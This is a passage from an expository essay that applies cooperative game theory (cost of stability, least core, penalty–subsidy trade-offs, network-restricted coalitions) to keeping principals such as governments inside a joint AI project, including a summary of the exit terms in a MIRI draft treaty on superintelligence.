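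The sponsor must pay 15, even though no pair gains more than 10 by leaving. At the least-core division, each of the three pairs is 10 short. Giving 10 to A would satisfy both pairs that include A, but B and C together would still be 10 short. Each dollar counts towards two pairs, whoever receives it, and the three shortfalls add up to 30, so the sponsor needs 15.

Paying every principal the full 10 would also work, but it would cost 30. Bachrach and colleagues use this method to show that n times the strong least-core value is always enough. Their 2018 paper adds a lower bound. A coalition that leaves has at most n − 1 members, so its total excess is at most n − 1 times the excess per member. The subsidy must therefore be at least n/(n − 1) times the strong least-core value. For three principals this minimum is 1.5 × 10 = 15, so the running example needs the smallest subsidy possible for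 a three-principal game with a largest excess of 10.

### When the members share a cost

*Minimal Subsidies in Expense Sharing Games* (Meir, Bachrach and Rosenschein, 2010) extends the idea to groups that share an expense. Let c(S) be what coalition S would pay on its own. A division of the bill is stable if no coalition S pays more than c(S). The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy toward the whole group's bill, c(N), that allows the members to cover the rest with a stable division.

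For the three hospitals, the smallest stabilizing subsidy is the 1.5 million dollars that the mayor must contribute. No pair of hospitals will pay more than 5 million, the price of the standard X-ray machine. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives 15 million and counts each hospital twice, so the three will pay at most 7.5 million of the 9 million cost, or 2.5 million each. In Bachrach and colleagues' story, the mayor first offers 3 million, which works but is twice what she needs to spend.

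Because the hospitals are interchangeable, the stable charge for each one is the lowest cost per member of any group size. One hospital alone would pay 5 million, two would pay 2.5 million each, and three would pay 3 million each, so the stable charge is 2.5 million each.

The multiplicative form is less dependable. The hospitals cover 7.5 million of the 9 million cost, a ratio of 0.83. We can also describe the same case by what the hospitals save compared with buying three standard machines. Each pair saves 5 million and all three save 6 million. The subsidy is still 1.5 million, but the ratio is now 7.5 to 6, or 1.25. Bachrach and colleagues prove that this change of description never changes the amount of the subsidy but can change the ratio, so a sponsor should budget by the amount.

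Real members are rarely interchangeable. In *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games*, Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues (2025) studied an association of farmers who share a vehicle to deliver to a common client. A coalition's cost is the cost of the cheapest round trip past its farms, which is slow to compute even for one large group. The farmers mainly had two complaints. Some thought they would pay less if they delivered alone, and some thought certain colleagues cost too much to include. The researchers therefore checked only single farmers and groups that leave out exactly one farmer, and they gave an exact formula for the subsidy that satisfies these groups. A local government could use it to estimate how much support the association needs.

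The sponsor of an AI project with ten principals could begin in the same way, checking 20 coalitions instead of 1,022. The result would be a lower bound on the subsidy, because a group of four or five principals might still gain by leaving. In the running example, the shortcut gives the full answer because three principals can only leave alone or in pairs.

### Paying 15 to save 10

If A and B leave, they make 90 and C makes nothing, so the break-up loses 10 of the 100. The sponsor would have to pay 15 to prevent that loss, which looks like a bad bargain.

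The 10, however, is value that nobody would have after the break-up, while the 15 is a transfer from the sponsor to the principals. Between them, the principals and the sponsor have 115 − 15 = 100 if the project holds together and 90 if A and B leave. An authority that gives everyone's money the same weight should therefore pay the 15, and would pay far more if it had to. Bachrach and colleagues describe such an authority, a benevolent sponsor that wants to keep a socially optimal coalition from falling apart.

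Raising the money might also destroy some value, for example because higher taxes discourage work. If each dollar raised destroyed more than 67 cents of value, collecting 15 would destroy more than the 10 that the subsidy saves.

Most sponsors would care less about the principals' money than about their own. The subsidy leaves the principals with 115 instead of the 90 they would have if A and B left, so they gain 25 and the sponsor spends 15. The sponsor benefits if it values a dollar of theirs at more than 60 cents of its own. A government might value money that highly when it goes to its own companies or close allies. A sponsor that counts only its own money will pay only if keeping the three together brings it another benefit worth at least 15 billion dollars a year, such as a lower risk of a dangerous race between rival projects.

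## How large can the necessary subsidy become?

In the running example, a stable division hands out 1.15 times what the project earns. With more principals or stronger breakaway groups, this ratio can be much higher. A sponsor that has to make a promise before anyone can estimate what each group could build would want to know how much higher. Bachrach and colleagues prove upper limits that depend only on the number of principals, n, and on a general property of the game:

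| Property of the game | Limit on total payment ÷ project value | 3 principals | 7 principals | 25 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a member never lowers a coalition's value (monotone) | n | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Merging separate coalitions never loses value (superadditive) | √n | 1.73 | 2.65 | 5 |
| Superadditive, and a coalition succeeds if its resources reach a threshold | below 2 | below 2 | below 2 | below 2 |
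| Superadditive, and only a coalition's size matters | 2 − 2/(n+1) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.92 |

The sponsor pays the part above 1. At a ratio of 1.75, a project that earns 100 needs a subsidy of 75.

Total payments to n principals never need to exceed n times the full project's value. In a monotone game no coalition is worth more than the full project, so paying each principal the project's full value satisfies every coalition. Payments need to be that high only if each principal could earn as much alone as all of them earn together. Seven governments might be in this position if each already had a complete copy of the finished AI system. If each could earn 100 with its copy and the joint project also earned 100, the sponsor would have to add 600. The seven would earn 700 apart, so a sponsor that cared only about total earnings would let them separate. A sponsor that feared seven competing projects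 might still pay the 600 to keep them together.

### Why the square root of n is enough

Superadditivity rules that case out, because seven principals who can each make 100 alone must then make at least 700 together. The limit falls from n to √n. The proof uses the balanced weights from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which shows that the smallest stable total equals the largest weighted sum of coalition values. Since no coalition is worth more than the full project, the ratio of that total to the project's value can't exceed the sum of the weights. The remaining step is to show that the weights never need to add up to more than √n.

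Suppose two coalitions with positive weights have no member in common. Take the smaller of the two weights away from both and give it to their union. Each principal's weights still add up to 1, and by superadditivity the weighted sum doesn't fall. Repeating this leaves only coalitions that overlap with one another, a result that Bachrach and colleagues take from Shapley's 1967 paper. There are then two cases:

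- **Some coalition T has at most √n members.** Every other coalition on the list shares a member with T. Go through the members of T and add up the weights of the coalitions each belongs to. This counts every weight at least once, and each member contributes exactly 1. The weights therefore add up to at most the size of T, which is at most √n.
- **Every coalition has more than √n members.** Multiply each weight by the size of its coalition and add the results. The sum is n, because each principal contributes 1. Every weight was multiplied by more than √n, so the weights themselves add up to less than n/√n, which is √n.

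For three principals, the true limit on the ratio is 1.5, which is lower than √3, because the only overlapping collection that matters is the three pairs, with a weight of one half each. The ratio would reach 1.5 if every pair could make the full 100. The pairs in the running example make less, so the ratio there is 1.15.

### Seven principals and seven trios

Games that come close to √n do exist. Number seven principals from 1 to 7, and suppose that these trios, and any larger groups that include one of them, could build the entire system and earn 100:

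$$123,\quad 145,\quad 167,\quad 246,\quad 257,\quad 347,\quad 356.$$

All other groups make nothing. Any two of the trios share exactly one principal, and each principal belongs to three trios. Mathematicians call this pattern the Fano plane. The game is superadditive because two groups with no member in common cannot both succeed.

Each trio must receive at least 100. Adding up the seven conditions counts every principal three times, so the total must be at least 700/3, or about 233.3. Paying each principal a seventh of this, about 33.3, meets every condition. The total is 7/3 of the 100 that the project earns, so the sponsor has to add about 133.3.

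The subsidy is smaller under a simple majority, in which any four of the seven principals could build the system. Paying each principal 25 is then enough, for a total of 175 and a ratio of 7/4. There are 35 groups of four that could leave, compared with only seven trios in the Fano plane, but each member has less to gain by leaving because four members share the 100 instead of three. If *any* three principals could succeed, two separate trios could make 200 between them and the game would no longer be superadditive. The Fano plane avoids this because any two of its trios overlap.

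The same construction works for larger numbers. With 13 principals and 13 groups of four, the ratio is 13/4, and with 31 principals and 31 groups of six, it is 31/6, or about 5.2. Bachrach and colleagues show that the ratio in games of this kind lies between √n − 1 and √n, so nobody can tighten the limit by much without further assumptions.

It is hard to imagine an AI project like this, because seven trios would have to match the full project exactly while the other 28 produced nothing. If each of the seven trios could make only 60, the necessary total would be 7/3 × 60 = 140 and the subsidy would be 40. If each could make less than about 43, the project would need no subsidy.

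### When size or computing power decides

Simple majority is the worst case if a group's value depends only on its size and the number of principals is odd. Every principal must receive the highest value per member that any group achieves. If that group contains more than half of the principals, it is worth no more than the full project, so the ratio is at most n divided by the group's size. The smallest such group has (n+1)/2 members, which gives the bound 2 − 2/(n+1). If the group is smaller, the full project must be worth at least as much as several such groups combined. With seven principals and groups of three, for example, the project must be worth at least as much as two groups, so the ratio is at most 7/6.

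The sponsor of such a project never has to contribute as much as the project earns. This result would apply to a group of similar hospitals or universities pooling data to train a model, but not to a project where one government supplies most of the chips.

Games with a threshold fit that case better. Suppose that training the system takes 100,000 chips, and that five principals hold 60,000, 50,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. A coalition that reaches the threshold earns 100, and any other earns nothing. This is a weighted voting game, with chips in place of votes. The principals hold only 180,000 chips in total, so two separate groups can't both reach the threshold, and the game is therefore superadditive.

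The sponsor can stabilize it by paying each principal 1 for every 1,000 chips. The principals then get 60, 50, 40, 20 and 10, for a total of 180, and any group that could reach the threshold receives at least 100. The smallest successful group, the holders of 60,000 and 40,000 chips, gets exactly 100. The others hold too few chips to succeed, so they get less than 100 between them, which keeps the total below 200. If the smallest successful group overshoots the threshold, the sponsor can pay its smallest member a little less to keep the group at 100. The same argument applies to every superadditive game of this type.

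The cheapest stable payment in the example is lower still, at 150. Every successful group includes at least two of the three largest holders, so it is enough to pay those three 50 each and the two smallest holders nothing. Bachrach and colleagues prove that paying in proportion to resources, with nobody receiving more than the project's full value, never costs more than twice the cheapest stable total. A sponsor might accept the extra 30 that the proportional rule costs in this example because the rule is easy to explain and gives small contributors something.

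The threshold is a crude model of AI development. Under it, 99,000 chips are worth nothing and chips beyond 100,000 add no value, but a group with somewhat fewer than 100,000 could probably build a somewhat weaker system. If partial success has value, the limit of 2 no longer holds and the sponsor has to use the limit of √n instead.

### Limits for a shared bill

The limits are different when principals want the same system and must divide its cost. Suppose that adding a member never lowers a group's cost and that merging groups never raises their total cost. Then n members can always cover at least 1/(ln n + 1) of the bill with a stable division, where ln is the natural logarithm. That minimum is 34 percent for seven members and 24 percent for 25.

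Bachrach and colleagues derive the limit by treating the game as a covering problem, where the goal is to find the cheapest collection of groups that includes everyone. A simple procedure shows where the logarithm comes from. It first chooses the group with the lowest cost per member and charges each member that amount. It then repeatedly chooses the group with the lowest cost per uncharged member and charges each of those members that amount, until everyone has a charge. The charges add up to the cost of all the chosen groups, so they cover at least the whole bill.

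Some coalition S may now be paying more than its own cost, c(S), but only by a limited factor. Just before the last member of S gets a charge, the procedure could have chosen S itself, at a cost of c(S) for that one member. The last charge is therefore at most c(S). By the same reasoning the second-to-last is at most c(S)/2, the third-to-last c(S)/3, and so on. Altogether S pays at most

$$c(S)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \le c(S)\,(\ln n + 1).$$

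Dividing every charge by ln n + 1 makes the cost split stable, and the members still cover at least 1/(ln n + 1) of the bill.

If a group's cost depends only on its size, the members can always cover more than half of the total cost. In the worst case, n members can cover a share of 1/2 + 1/(2n − 2), which is three quarters for three members. The three hospitals would be in this worst case if the large X-ray machine didn't exist. They would have to buy two standard machines for 10 million dollars, and a stable division could collect at most 7.5 million from them.

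### What the largest excess reveals

A sponsor may know more than the number of principals. Suppose that negotiations have shown how small the principals can make the largest excess, which is the strong least-core value, ε. In a superadditive game with an empty core, the subsidy then lies between two multiples of it:

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{cost of stability} \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

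The lower limit holds for every game, superadditive or not. The upper limit comes from the overlapping weights. If every coalition gave up ε of its claim, the 100 would be enough to satisfy them all. The weights sum to at most √n, so the weighted sum of the claims exceeds 100 by at most ε√n.

In the running example, where ε is 10, these limits are 15 and 17.3, and the subsidy is 15. With three principals, the weights never need to add up to more than 1.5, which lowers the upper limit to 15 as well. The subsidy is therefore exactly 1.5 times the least-core value in any superadditive game with three principals and an empty core. In the Fano game, the least-core value is 57.1, the limits are 66.7 and 151, and the subsidy is 133.3.

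This limit is most useful when groups would gain little by leaving. Suppose ten principals share a project worth 100 and can find a division under which no group would gain more than 2 by leaving. The subsidy is then between 2.2 and 6.3. If the sponsor knew only that there were ten principals, it could not rule out a subsidy of 216.

### When some principals can't combine

These limits all assume that any group of principals could leave together, but some groups probably couldn't. Two governments might refuse to share secrets, or export controls might stop one from sending chips to the other. In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson proposed drawing the principals as a network, with a link between any two who can deal directly. A coalition can act on its own only if its members are all connected, directly or through one another.

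If B and C in the running example can't deal with each other directly, their pair is worth nothing. The division (70, 20, 10) then gives A and B their 90 and A and C their 80, so the sponsor doesn't need to pay the subsidy of 15. Removing either of the other links instead would also make the core non-empty. B and C would get 35 and 25 with all the links and the subsidy, but without their link every stable division gives A at least 70, B at most 20 and C at most 10.

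The same happens in any superadditive game whose network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no closed loop. Le Breton, Owen and Weber proved in 1992 that such a game always has a stable division. A single loop can change this. Take five principals and suppose that any three of them could build a system worth 100 if they are connected:

- **In a line, 1–2–3–4–5**, the only connected trios are 123, 234 and 345. All of them need principal 3, who can take the whole 100, and no subsidy is necessary.
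- **In a ring, where 5 also has a link to 1**, there are five connected trios, and each principal belongs to three of them. The total must be at least 5/3 × 100, so the sponsor has to pay 66.7, exactly as much as if everyone could deal with everyone.

One new agreement between principals 1 and 5 therefore raises the subsidy from 0 to 66.7. A sponsor that saves money because two governments do not talk to each other may have to pay a larger subsidy if they reconcile.

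Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia showed in *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games* (2011) that a network with one ring never requires total payments above twice the project's value. The sponsor can pay one principal in the ring the full value of the project, so that no group containing it would leave. The others no longer form a ring, so the payments needed to keep them total at most the project's value. They also showed that if only pairs could leave, the ratio of total payments to the project's value is at most 1.5. If the principals belong to fixed blocs and could leave only with members of their own bloc, the ratio is at most the square root of the largest bloc's size. For ten principals in blocs of no more than four, this lowers the limit from 3.16 to 2.

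For more complicated networks, *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* (Meir, Zick and colleagues, 2013) uses treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Computing it involves sorting the principals into overlapping groups, or bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Every two linked principals must share a bag, and all the bags that contain a given principal must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, in the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a network that links all n principals to each other has treewidth n − 1.

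The total payment never needs to exceed the project's value multiplied by one more than the treewidth. The argument is simplest for a superadditive game in which each group makes either 100 or nothing. We search the tree of bags from the outside towards the centre and stop at the first bag where the principals in it and beyond it include a connected group that could make 100. We then pay 100 to everyone in that bag. Any other group that could make 100 must overlap with the one we found. If that other group had no members in the bag, it would have to lie entirely beyond the bag, and the search would have stopped sooner. So every group that could make 100 includes someone who receives 100.

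If the bags can be arranged in a single row, the limit is one less than the size of the largest bag. The ring of five fits into a row of three bags, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5}, so its limit is 2, while its actual ratio is 5/3.

*Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs*, by Bousquet, Li and Vetta, replaces treewidth with a sharper measure, the thicket number. It is defined using families of connected groups in which every two groups share a member. For each family, we find the fewest principals needed to include someone from every group, and the thicket number is the largest result over all such families. It is 1 for a tree and 2 for the ring of five. When everyone is linked to everyone else, it is about n/2, half the limit that treewidth gives. For a large superadditive game, however, the √n limit is lower than either.

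The 2013 paper describes networks in which no principal has more than six links, yet the ratio can be arbitrarily high if there are enough principals. This disproved a conjecture by Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia that the ratio never exceeds the largest number of links that any one principal has. Limiting each government to a few partners would therefore not protect the sponsor from a large subsidy if those partnerships still formed many loops.

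### How close would a real project come?

A worst-case limit gives little information about the subsidy a particular project needs. For seven principals in a superadditive game worth 100, the √n limit allows any subsidy from 0 to 165. The amount needed within that range depends on what each group could earn by leaving, which the limit doesn't take into account.

Results from cost sharing suggest that the subsidy needed in typical cases can be much smaller than the guarantees imply. In one standard problem, members pay for a network that connects them all to a common source, and the connections may run through places that are not members. Bachrach and colleagues describe a method for this problem that guarantees to recover only half of the cost. A different method, published by Skorin-Kapov in 1995, recovered at least 92 percent in every case tested. The two methods are not fully comparable,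 because the first must also prevent groups from gaining by lying about how much they value the connection. These results also don't show how large a subsidy an AI project would need, since nobody has measured what its possible breakaway groups are worth.

The sponsor also has to check that the game is superadditive. If any three of seven principals could earn 100, but all seven together also earned only 100, two separate trios would earn 200. Keeping all seven in one project would require total payments of 233.3, and therefore a subsidy of 133.3. If the sponsor instead accepted two projects of three, with one principal left over, the same payments would be stable and the subsidy would be only 33.3.

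## Can penalties for leaving replace part of the subsidy?

A sponsor can keep principals in a project by penalizing them for leaving as well as by paying them to stay. *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation* (Liu, Qi and Xu, 2018) combines the two and calculates how much subsidy a given penalty replaces. In the running example, a penalty of 10 billion dollars a year on any pair that leaves replaces the whole subsidy of 15 billion.

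### The penalty–subsidy function

Suppose that any coalition that leaves loses a fixed amount z. It can then count on only v(S) − z, and the smallest subsidy that keeps everyone in the project is

$$\begin{aligned} \omega(z) = \text{minimum of } \ & x(N) - v(N) \\ \text{subject to } \ & x(S) \ge v(S) - z \ \text{ for every } S \ne \emptyset, N. \end{aligned}$$

In the running example, adding the three pair conditions gives 2x(N) ≥ 230 − 3z. The principals must therefore receive at least 115 − 1.5z, of which the project earns 100:

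$$\omega(z) = 15 - 1.5z \quad \text{for } 0 \le z \le 10.$$

With no penalty, the subsidy is the cost of stability. With no subsidy, the penalty is 10, the strong least-core value.

If the charge is t for each departing member instead, a pair loses 2t. The subsidy is then 15 − 3t, which reaches zero at t = 5, the weak least-core value. Only pairs matter in this example, so a fixed charge of 4 has the same effect as a charge of 2 per member:

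| Charge per pair | Charge per member | Subsidy | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 53 | 33 | 23 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A penalty that works raises no money, because nobody leaves. The sponsor saves 15 only because the principals settle for 15 less.

With a charge per member, the subsidy always falls by n for each unit of t. With a fixed charge, the rate depends on which coalitions threaten to leave, and it can change as the charge rises. Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* gives an example with four people who each need to run a job on a machine. Their cost is the time they wait, weighted by the urgency of the job, and any group that leaves gets its own machine. Keeping all four on one machine takes a subsidy of 55 without a penalty. A penalty of 5 lowers the subsidy to 35, a penalty of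 10 lowers it to 20, and a penalty of 19.5 makes the subsidy unnecessary.

The first 5 of penalty reduces the subsidy by 20, and the next 5 reduces it by only 15. When the penalty is small, the main threat is that all four members leave separately, so the fixed penalty applies four times. As it rises, the threats come from larger groups, and the penalty applies fewer times. A sponsor that can impose only a small penalty may therefore still save a good deal.

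Computing the whole function can be slow when there are many coalitions. Liu, Qi and Xu provide an exact algorithm and an approximate one. *Lagrangian heuristic for simultaneous subsidization and penalization* describes a way to find workable combinations of subsidy and penalty for groups that share a delivery round.

### Which departures need a penalty?

The fixed charge also applies to a principal that leaves alone, which is unnecessary in the running example because nobody gains by leaving alone. In *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013) look for the smallest total reduction in coalition values that produces a stable division. Their solution leaves a coalition's value unchanged if its members have no reason to leave, and otherwise lowers it to what the members receive in the project.

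In the running example, these reductions must add up to at least 30, because the pairs could make 230 in total and any division of the 100 gives them 200. Taking 10 from each pair gives the division (50, 30, 20), while taking all 30 from the pair B and C gives (70, 20, 10). Both divisions are stable and require the same total reduction, but A gets 20 more under the second, so a dispute about penalties would also be about shares.

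If a departing group faces a joint penalty, its members also have to agree on how much each pays. A charge per member settles this in advance, though it may penalize some departures more than necessary.

### Schemes that pay for themselves

Bejan and Gómez's regulator taxes each principal 5 to finance the subsidy of 15. Principals who leave still owe the tax, so it is in effect a penalty of 5 per member for leaving. The taxes need not be equal. If A paid the full 15, the principals would end up with 40, 35 and 25, which is also stable as long as A still owes the tax after leaving. *Undominated nonnegative excesses and core extensions of transferable utility games* proposes making the largest tax as small as possible, which means 5 each here.

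Liu, Qi and Xu (2024), in *Stabilizing Grand Cooperation via Cost Adjustment*, change a price that everyone pays instead of charging particular coalitions. In an example from Qi's talk, four jobs take 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of time, and switching on a machine costs 9.5. The cheapest plan for the full group uses two machines and costs 38, including waiting time, but a stable division of the cost can collect only 37.3. If an authority raises the price of a machine to 10, the plan costs 39 and a stable division can collect 38. The authority covers the missing 1 with the extra 0.5 it collects on each of the two machines. A breakaway group would pay the higher price and get nothing back.

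The new price must also keep the intended plan the cheapest one for the full group and keep the total cost within a set range. Finding suitable prices can be computationally hard, though Liu and colleagues have fast methods for some types of game. A cloud company or a group of chip-producing states could use this approach by charging all AI developers more and returning the extra revenue to the shared project. This would work only if a breakaway group had to buy from the same suppliers.

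### What could an AI project take away?

A penalty has to reduce what principals would have after leaving. Losing their share of the project's income doesn't count, because the excess already accounts for that loss.

The simplest method is a deposit that principals forfeit if they leave. Like any one-off exit cost, it would have to match years of gains from leaving. A and B together would have to deposit about 30 billion dollars if the gain lasted three years, or 200 billion if it were permanent and discounted at 5 percent. If each principal had to deposit half of the 200 billion, C would need 100 billion dollars to join a project that pays it 20 billion a year.

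The project could also cut off access to its models or chips. This would hurt A and B if they planned to build on the shared system, but not if they had already copied its parameters. A project that lets members use the system remotely, without giving them the parameters, would have more to withhold.

A notice period is a weaker deterrent. If A and B still received their 80 during a year's notice, the notice would only delay their gain. The delay would matter if they expected their own system to stay ahead for just three years. If they had to stop work and received nothing for the year, they would lose 80 and need eight years to recover it at 10 a year.

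Members could also promise not to train a rival system for some time after leaving. Such a promise fits the running example best, because principals gain from leaving only when they build something together. A proposal for an AI project modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat would go further by banning frontier training outside the project.

Penalties and subsidies can take forms other than money. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) describes both for groups that pool resources but can't freely transfer the benefits. A penalty lowers what each member of a breakaway group can get, and a subsidy adds to the full group's resources. For an AI project, the subsidy could be extra computing time.

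### Membership and withdrawal in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty with unusually detailed exit terms. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and is designed to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until that can be done safely. It would not create a joint AI project, but it has the same problem of keeping states from leaving.

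Members could keep their AI chips and continue to run existing models. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would normally get approval to sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules are stricter for chip-making equipment. Even a sale between members would need the agreement of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China), which would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Outsiders could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, though members could decide to ban this too.

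A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During that time it would have to hand over or disable all of its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If credible evidence later emerged that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its work, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its facilities. The notice period has precedents, since the Outer Space Treaty requires a year and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the demands on a departing state go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

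They also list stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require continuing approval from several countries, or members could keep important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

These terms are much harsher than a penalty of 10 on a pair that could make 90. If principals in the running example had to give up their chips when they left, a breakaway pair might be worth almost nothing. Nearly any division of the 100 would then be stable, including one that gave C nothing. The sponsor would save the whole subsidy, but B and C could no longer use the threat of leaving to get a fair share.

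### Would anyone sign?

An exit penalty doesn't bind principals who never join. If the project relied on penalties alone, A and B would together receive 80, but they could make 90 by working as a pair from the start. The penalty–subsidy function doesn't distinguish leaving from never joining, because it subtracts z from the value of every coalition outside the project. The MIRI draft addresses this by denying chips to outsiders as well. A sponsor without such power would still have to pay the subsidy or get the principals to sign before they knew how much a pair could make.

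Penalties can also make principals more willing to join. Suppose C is deciding whether to build a data centre that would be useful only to the shared project. Once it is built, A and B could threaten to leave unless C gave up part of its share, so C might decide not to build it. A known penalty makes the threat less credible and lets C estimate its losses in advance. If the penalty went to the members who stayed, C would receive 10 a year after A and B left, whereas it would lose its part of a subsidy that depends on everyone staying. Agreeing on the terms early would avoid a negotiation like the one over Britain's financial settlement with the European Union, which took place after Britain had given notice.

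This protection depends on whether anyone can enforce the penalty against A. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and the United States or China would be much harder to punish. Under their draft, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft therefore lets any member act on its own, subject to review by the same Council. In practice, enforcement would require the United States and China each to be willing to confront the other.

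Uneven enforcement would also change the division. If A supplied most of the chips and could protect any partner from punishment, the penalty would apply only when B and C left together. Each unit of penalty would lower the subsidy by 0.5, so replacing the whole subsidy would require a penalty of 30. A would then be 15 better off than under the full subsidy, and B and C would each be 15 worse off.

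A penalty can also hold together a project that should break up. In Qi's one-machine example, the four people have a total cost of 115 when they share the machine, but only 60 when each uses a separate one. Sharing makes sense only if the three extra machines would cost more than 55, and Qi's figures don't include their price. A penalty of 19.5 keeps everyone on the one machine either way and costs the authority nothing. If the authority had to pay a subsidy of 55 instead, it would have a reason to check whether sharing was worthwhile.

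An AI project could likewise fall behind its competitors, or a member could decide that the project's system was unsafe. A penalty only for building a rival system would let that member withdraw its money and staff without penalty. Scher and colleagues could not make the same exception for a state that left with its chips, because they consider superintelligence dangerous to everyone even if only one country builds it.

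## Should the subsidy reward the principals with the strongest outside options?

A sponsor that pays only the minimum has no say in who receives the money. With the minimum subsidy of 15, the only stable payments are 55 to A, 35 to B and 25 to C. The largest payment goes to the principal with the best outside options, meaning what it could get outside the project, alone or with partners. The sponsor may have to accept this, but every principal can then see that improving its outside options is a way to get a larger payment later.

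### What the subsidy gives A a reason to do

At the smallest subsidy, each pair receives exactly what it could make by leaving. Solving the three equations gives A's payment:

$$x_A = \frac{v(AB) + v(AC) - v(BC)}{2}.$$

The payments to B and C have the same form. The value of the project itself, v(N), doesn't appear.

Suppose A prepares to leave without intending to go. It might reserve data-centre space at home and train engineers who can run the system without help from the others. Its partnerships with B and C would then each earn 8 more, raising AB to 98 and AC to 88. The pair values now add up to 246, so the stable payments must total half of that, 123, and the subsidy rises from 15 to 23. A's payment rises by 8 to 63, while B and C receive the same as before. A therefore gains from any preparation that costs it less than 8 a year, even though the project still earns 100 and nobody leaves.

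The table compares this with other things A could do, before subtracting what they cost A:

| What A does | Project earns | Subsidy | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 15 | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| Raises AB and AC by 8 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 35 | 25 |
| Raises only the full project by 8 | 108 | 7 | 55 | 35 | 25 |
| Raises AB, AC and the full project by 8 | 108 | 15 | 63 | 35 | 25 |
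| Lowers BC by 8 | 100 | 11 | 59 | 31 | 21 |

If A improves only the shared project, the sponsor cuts the subsidy by the same amount and A gains nothing. A gains from an investment that is useful everywhere, such as more chips, but only because it could take the chips if it left. A can also gain by damaging B and C's alternative, for instance by blocking their chip imports. This also saves the sponsor 4, so a sponsor concerned only with its budget might not object.

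Without a sponsor, A's preparations to leave would move the least core from (50, 30, 20) to (55.3, 27.3, 17.3). B and C would each lose 2.7, so they would have a reason to stop A. With a sponsor, they would lose nothing and have no reason to stop A. They might also prepare to leave. If every pair could eventually make 100, the sponsor would have to pay 50 and each principal would receive 50. A would then be worse off than at the start, and all three would have paid for preparations that nobody used.

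### What would a fairer floor cost?

The sponsor could also promise each principal a minimum payment, or floor. An obvious floor is what each would receive under some agreed division of the 100. The sponsor then looks for the cheapest stable payments that give each principal at least its floor.

If the floor is the least-core division, (50, 30, 20), the subsidy stays at 15, because the usual payments of 55, 35 and 25 already give each principal more than the floor.

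The Shapley value, which averages what each principal adds over all orders of joining, gives A 41.7, B 31.7 and C 26.7. C's usual payment of 25 is now too low and must rise to 26.7, while A and B together must still receive 90 or they will leave. The total is 116.7, so the subsidy is 16.7. This is enough to keep the other two pairs in the project as well, as long as A receives at least 53.3 and B at least 33.3.

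Under an equal split, C must receive 33.3. A and B together still need 90, so the total is 123.3 and the subsidy is 23.3. B must receive at least its floor of 33.3, and A must receive at least 46.7 to stop it from leaving with C. A and B can divide the 90 in any way that meets both minimums.

In the last two cases, only C's floor matters. Each dollar the floor rises above 25 costs the sponsor a dollar, because the sponsor can't take anything from A or B. Raising C to an equal share of the 100 costs 8.3 more than the minimum subsidy, about the same as rewarding A for its preparations.

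In Bejan and Gómez's *Core extensions for non-balanced TU-games*, a regulator taxes back the subsidy, and the divisions that can remain form the extended core. In the running example, these are the divisions of the 100 that give A at most 55, B at most 35 and C at most 25. A floor costs nothing beyond the 15 exactly when it belongs to this set, as the least core does. The Shapley value and the equal split fall outside it because both give C more than 25. According to Gómez, the extended core is never empty and coincides with the core whenever the core is nonempty.

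Gonzalez and Grabisch, in *Preserving coalitional rationality for non-balanced games*, classify the extended core as a solution that assigns money to groups as well as individuals. In the example, each principal gets its stable payment and the three together owe 15. They still have to agree on how to split the debt, which is another dispute about fairness.

Bachrach and colleagues suggest that future research study a stricter condition, under which the stable divisions of the subsidized total must include a fair one, such as the Shapley value. Under the Shapley value, each principal receives a third of the subsidy on top of its original share. A and B are together 16.7 short of their 90, so each needs 8.3 more. C must also get 8.3, which brings the subsidy to 25 and the payments to 50, 40 and 35. If the final payments had to be equal, each principal would need 45 and the subsidy would be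 35. A floor needs a smaller subsidy because it lets A receive more than the fair rule would give it.

People asked to choose a fair division may want something between these rules. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2020) had impartial observers divide money among people whose groups could earn different amounts. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. In the running example, an even mixture would give C 30, and using it as a floor would require a subsidy of 20.

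### Does a good outside option deserve a reward?

One argument for the unequal payments is that they reflect each principal's contribution. Without A, the others would earn 60, so A adds 40 to the project. By the same measure, B adds 20 and C adds 10. Each principal's stable payment is the amount they add plus 15.

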